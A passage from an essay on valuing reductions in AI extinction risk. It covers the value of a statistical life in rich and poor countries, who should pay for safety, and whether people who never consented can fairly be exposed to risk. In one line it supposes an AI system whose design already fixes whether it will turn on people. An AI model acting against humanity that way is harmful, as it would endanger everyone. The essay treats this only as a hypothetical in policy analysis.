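Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill live in countries with a low VSL. Chevalier reports that European estimates are about half the American ones, in line with incomes, and the figure is far lower in poor countries. She also doubts that the amount Americans spend to save some American lives shows how much they would spend to save everyone.

Suppose the world consists of one billion people with incomes of $60,000 and seven billion with incomes of $7,000, which is roughly right for its total output. If the VSL is 120 times income everywhere, it is $7.2 million in the rich countries and $840,000 in the poor ones. A one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk is then worth:

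| Value placed on each life | To the rich countries | To the poor countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's own VSL | $7.2 billion | $5.9 billion | $13.1 billion |
| $7.2 million for everyone | $7.2 billion | $50.4 billion | $57.6 billion |
| $840,000 for everyone | $0.8 billion | $5.9 billion | $6.7 billion |

National values give an eighth of the world's people more than half of the weight. Counting every life at $7.2 million would weight people equally, but it could justify charging poor people more for protection than it is worth to them. If everyone paid an equal share of a $30 billion safety programme, each person would pay $3.75. The programme would easily pass the test in the second row, yet each person in a poor country values the protection at only 84 cents.

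The answer depends on who pays. Under log utility, a dollar is worth about 8.6 times as much to someone with $7,000 as to someone with $60,000, so a life worth $840,000 in a poor country's dollars is worth $7.2 million in a rich country's. Weighting every life equally therefore means using the second row if rich countries pay and the third row if poor countries do. Rich countries are the ones building advanced AI and could pay to make it safe, so the second row is the better guide to what they should spend.

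Governments don't usually count foreigners when they put a value on safety. Shulman and Thornley give one precedent for counting them, the Biden administration's estimate of the harm from carbon dioxide, which included harm to people outside the United States.

Counting everyone equally raises what rich countries should pay for safety, but it could also raise the risk that the world as a whole would choose to run. Poorer people have more to gain from AI, so they may accept more danger to get it. In Jones's 2023 model with gamma at 2, the average American would accept a 7.1 percent extinction risk in return for infinite consumption, while someone who consumes half as much would accept 14.3 percent.

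### Risks that nobody chose

A roofer gets extra pay for the danger of her job and can turn the job down, but someone who might die because of an AI company's decision has usually received nothing and can't refuse. Keeney (1980), in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, describes the same problem with power plants, where a small group often bears the risk and a different group benefits. Multiplying the roofer's VSL by the number of people at risk estimates what they might have agreed to, but doesn't mean they agreed.

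The philosopher John Broome argued in 1978 that such estimates depend on not knowing who will die. Suppose a government knows that a project will kill one person but not which one. Everybody might accept a small payment for a small risk, and the project would pass a cost-benefit test. If the government knew who the victim would be, it would have to ask that person, who would probably refuse any sum. Broome saw no reason why not knowing the victim's identity should make the death acceptable. He considered this a problem for pricing lives in money, not a reason to stop every project that might kill someone.

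Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that people have to decide before they know the outcome. Someone who drives to work accepts a small chance of death, and it would be odd to call that a mistake just because she would have stayed at home had she known she would crash. They add that almost everything a government does, from building roads to approving medicines, puts somebody at slight risk. If every person could veto every risk, the government could do almost nothing, and many people would die for lack of roads and medicines. A citizen who accepts the whole set of policies will probably be better off.

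These replies are convincing for roads, but less so for extinction. The argument that most people come out ahead relies on many separate risks, so that their gains across the whole set exceed their losses. A risk of extinction doesn't average out, because a single extinction event would also wipe out everyone's gains from every other policy.

Broome's objection changes too, because extinction would kill everyone, and the only unknown is whether it will happen. Johnson gives the example of a peach that has a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying a lethal germ. The peach either has the germ or it doesn't, and the odds only describe what the person holding it knows. Much the same may also be true of an AI system whose design already determines whether it will turn on people. If everyone knew that it would, no payment would be enough. It is still reasonable to act on probabilities, since people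 have nothing else to go on, but finding out whether the system is dangerous is more valuable than negotiating the compensation. This also counts against a developer that could have tested a system further and chose not to.

Actual compensation would hardly be possible, because some people would refuse any price. In the 1997 British survey, 16 respondents would accept no extra risk of death, so a rule of unanimous consent would forbid the project however small the danger. The usual alternative is for a government to decide on everyone's behalf. Shulman and Thornley argue that cost-benefit analysis suits a democracy because it seldom asks citizens to pay much more than is in their own interests. That is a good defence of taxing people to make them safer, but a much weaker defence of letting a company make them less safe. Even if American voters approved the risk, about 96 percent of the people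 it might kill would have had no vote.
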